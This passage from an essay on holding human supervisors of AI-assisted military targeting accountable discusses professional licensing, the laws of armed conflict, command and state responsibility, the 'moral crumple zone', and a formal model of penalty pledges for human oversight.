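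In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the civilian harm programme with 70 full-time staff and moving its centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have announced a decision, though it says it remains committed to reducing civilian harm. On 4 November it was still calling the legal review "forthcoming", according to Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

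Senior officers are still leaving. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced in July that he would retire nearly a year early "for personal reasons" (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* counts nearly two dozen military leaders, including civilian service secretaries, who have left under Hegseth, almost none with a public explanation. Hegseth calls his cuts to the number of generals and admirals "accountability". A licensing authority would at least have to say what an officer had done wrong. Democrats take over the congressional defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They can demand explanations and attach conditions to funding, but they can't reappoint the lawyers.

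### Duties beyond the employer

Doctors and lawyers have duties that their employers can't cancel. A surgeon employed by a hospital must put her patient first, and she can lose her licence over an operation that her manager told her to perform. A company's lawyer may not help it commit fraud. Supporters of licensing hope it would give supervisors a similar duty, though an officer supervising autonomous weapons would owe hers to people on the ground who never chose her and may support the enemy.

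LOAC already protects medical staff in this way. Article 16 of Additional Protocol I forbids anyone to compel them to act against medical ethics, or to punish them for care that complies with those ethics. In 2014 a US Navy nurse refused to continue force-feeding hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay. The Navy considered discharging him, the American Nurses Association supported him, and the Navy dropped the case the following year. That support may have helped him, but he spent months not knowing whether he would lose his career.

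Soldiers have a more limited duty to disobey. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, following orders is no defence to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a clinic because it treats enemy fighters would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to strike the weapons store with a family of six upstairs probably would not be, because experts disagree about how many deaths would be excessive. Military law generally presumes that orders are lawful, so an officer who refuses one and is wrong can face a court martial.

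A professional duty to refuse any strike she considers disproportionate would therefore put the officer in an impossible position, and different officers would refuse different orders. Some countries give officers more freedom to refuse on grounds of conscience. In 2005 a German court ruled in favour of Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because it might support the Iraq war, but his case did not involve an order in combat.

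A duty about what the officer signs would be easier to reconcile with military command. She would have to refuse to certify that she had checked a target if she had lacked the time or information to do it. Her commander could still order the strike, but he would have to approve it in his own name. She would not be disobeying a lawful order, and the record would show who had decided to strike without a check. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that military discipline includes refusing unlawful orders. She wants units to have procedures for reporting and investigating misuse of AI, and to correct unlawful decisions in training promptly and predictably.

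### The operator, the commander and the state

If the officer approves a family's house as a target because she believes it is a weapons store, she has probably not committed a war crime, even if she was careless. For a war crime, the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The Asser Institute paper argues that people who operate autonomous weapons may have too little control over the attack to meet this requirement. Some lawyers would extend liability to operators who foresee and accept a risk to civilians. National military law can also punish negligence, and commanders can impose discipline without a trial, as they did after the Kunduz hospital strike.

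Command responsibility concerns superiors who fail to control their subordinates. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew, or had information that should have led him to conclude, that the subordinate was committing it or about to, and he did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined, goes somewhat further, because a military commander can be guilty if he merely "should have known" about the crime.

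However, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, so the commander is not liable under it for an honest mistake by the officer. He may still be liable for his own decisions. West says a commander must understand how a system works and use it as intended, and is liable for a resulting war crime if he doesn't. The Asser Institute similarly notes arguments for holding commanders responsible if they recklessly deploy an unpredictable weapon.

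The state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. It must stop any unlawful conduct and make full reparation. West distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software behaviour. Neither involves human fault, so nobody is criminally liable for either. But she argues that a state that chooses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk of errors and must answer for any unlawful attacks that result. In practice, victims may have no court in which to sue, and the state may deny responsibility.

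West thinks the fear of an "accountability gap" is overblown. Many civilian deaths in war involve no crime, with or without AI, and she asks only whether AI makes it harder than it already is to hold anyone responsible. The Asser Institute is more worried about the operator's lack of control, but it too looks to commanders and the state to answer for errors. Neither paper gives much reason to make the operator the main person to blame.

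A licence could make a commander easier or harder to hold liable. If the authority suspends an officer's licence and tells her commander, he can hardly claim that he had no warning when he lets her keep approving targets. But if her licence is valid, he can argue that he reasonably relied on a qualified person. A better licensing examination makes that argument more convincing, even if he gave her 20 seconds to review each target.

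### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Htin applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. The driver could have watched the road and braked, but Uber was also at fault. Federal investigators criticised its supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later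 pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. They brought no criminal charge against Uber.

Htin also describes social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The officer is in a similar position. If she rejects the weapons store as a target, its rockets may hit a town tonight, and if she approves it, she may kill a family.

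A personal licence could easily expose the supervisor to more blame for errors, since a ministry could point to it when blaming her. Htin argues that when regulators require a task people can't do reliably, they are in effect requiring a breach of duty. A licence for checking 1,000 targets a day would require such a breach, because people can't reliably check that many.

A licence could instead protect the supervisor if it also bound her employer. American airline pilots must declare before each flight that they are fit to fly, and if a pilot reports being too tired, a passenger airline may not let them continue. A supervisor's licence could similarly be valid only if she had a minimum time for each target, access to the underlying intelligence and a working way to stop the strike. If her commander ignored those conditions, her approval of a strike would count as his.

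The rule would need a way to settle disputes about what happened. Htin proposes presuming a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can prove it followed a recognised standard. The licensing authority could similarly presume that the officer lacked the required time and information unless the armed force could show from its records that she had them. This would also give the force a reason to keep the records.

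### How large a penalty can be

In September 2026, Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, published a formal model that deals with the size of penalties for companies rather than individual supervisors. In the model, a company sells work done by AI and promises that competent people stand ready to correct it. The client can't see whether this is true, so the company pledges to pay a penalty if the work fails. A company without competent people would have to pay too often, so a large enough pledge is evidence that the company has them.

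For work worth v, the pledge L must satisfy:

v/θ ≤ L ≤ min(K, m × v)

Here θ is the chance that the client can establish a failure, K is the money the company can raise, and m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. Suppose the work is worth €100,000, clients can establish half of all failures, the company can raise €500,000 and courts enforce up to four times the loss. Any pledge from €200,000 to €400,000 would work. A smaller one would prove nothing, and courts would not fully enforce a larger one. If the company checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the checker may repeat the model's mistakes, and failures become harder to prove. If θ falls to 0.2, the minimum pledge rises to €500,000, which is more than courts would enforce, so no pledge works.

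The model's main result concerns m, and it rests on three assumptions:

- Courts enforce a large penalty in full if they recognise a legitimate interest in keeping human oversight real, and otherwise award only the actual loss.
- They recognise that interest only if a pledge of that kind would be informative at the multiple the market expects.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure and how much the checker shares the AI's mistakes.

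The expected multiple therefore depends partly on its previous value. If F(m) is the share of cases in which a pledge would be informative at multiple m, and λ is the extra multiple that courts allow, the next expected multiple is 1 + λF(m). With values chosen to represent England, λ is 3, and the expected multiple settles at 4 if it starts above 1.77 and at 1 if it starts below. At 1, courts enforce only the actual loss, so no pledge can show that oversight is real. In one simulation, insurers withdraw so much cover that companies can pledge only 1.5 times the value of the work. After three periods, the expected multiple has fallen below 1.77, and it doesn't recover when the cover returns.

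Bauer chose these values from legal sources and earlier modelling rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised the interest the result depends on. The model also doesn't show that harsher punishment makes people supervise worse.

The first inequality is still useful for thinking about the officer. If reviewers catch one careless approval in 20, the penalty must be 20 times the harm to equal it on average, and no penalty on one officer could be that large when the harm is a family's death. If they catch half, the penalty need only be twice the harm. That favours spending on records and random checks before increasing penalties. Severe penalties could also lead her to block many valid targets or hide her mistakes, as the missile officers hid their cheating. A month's suspension for most careless approvals would probably deter her more than a very rare court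 martial.
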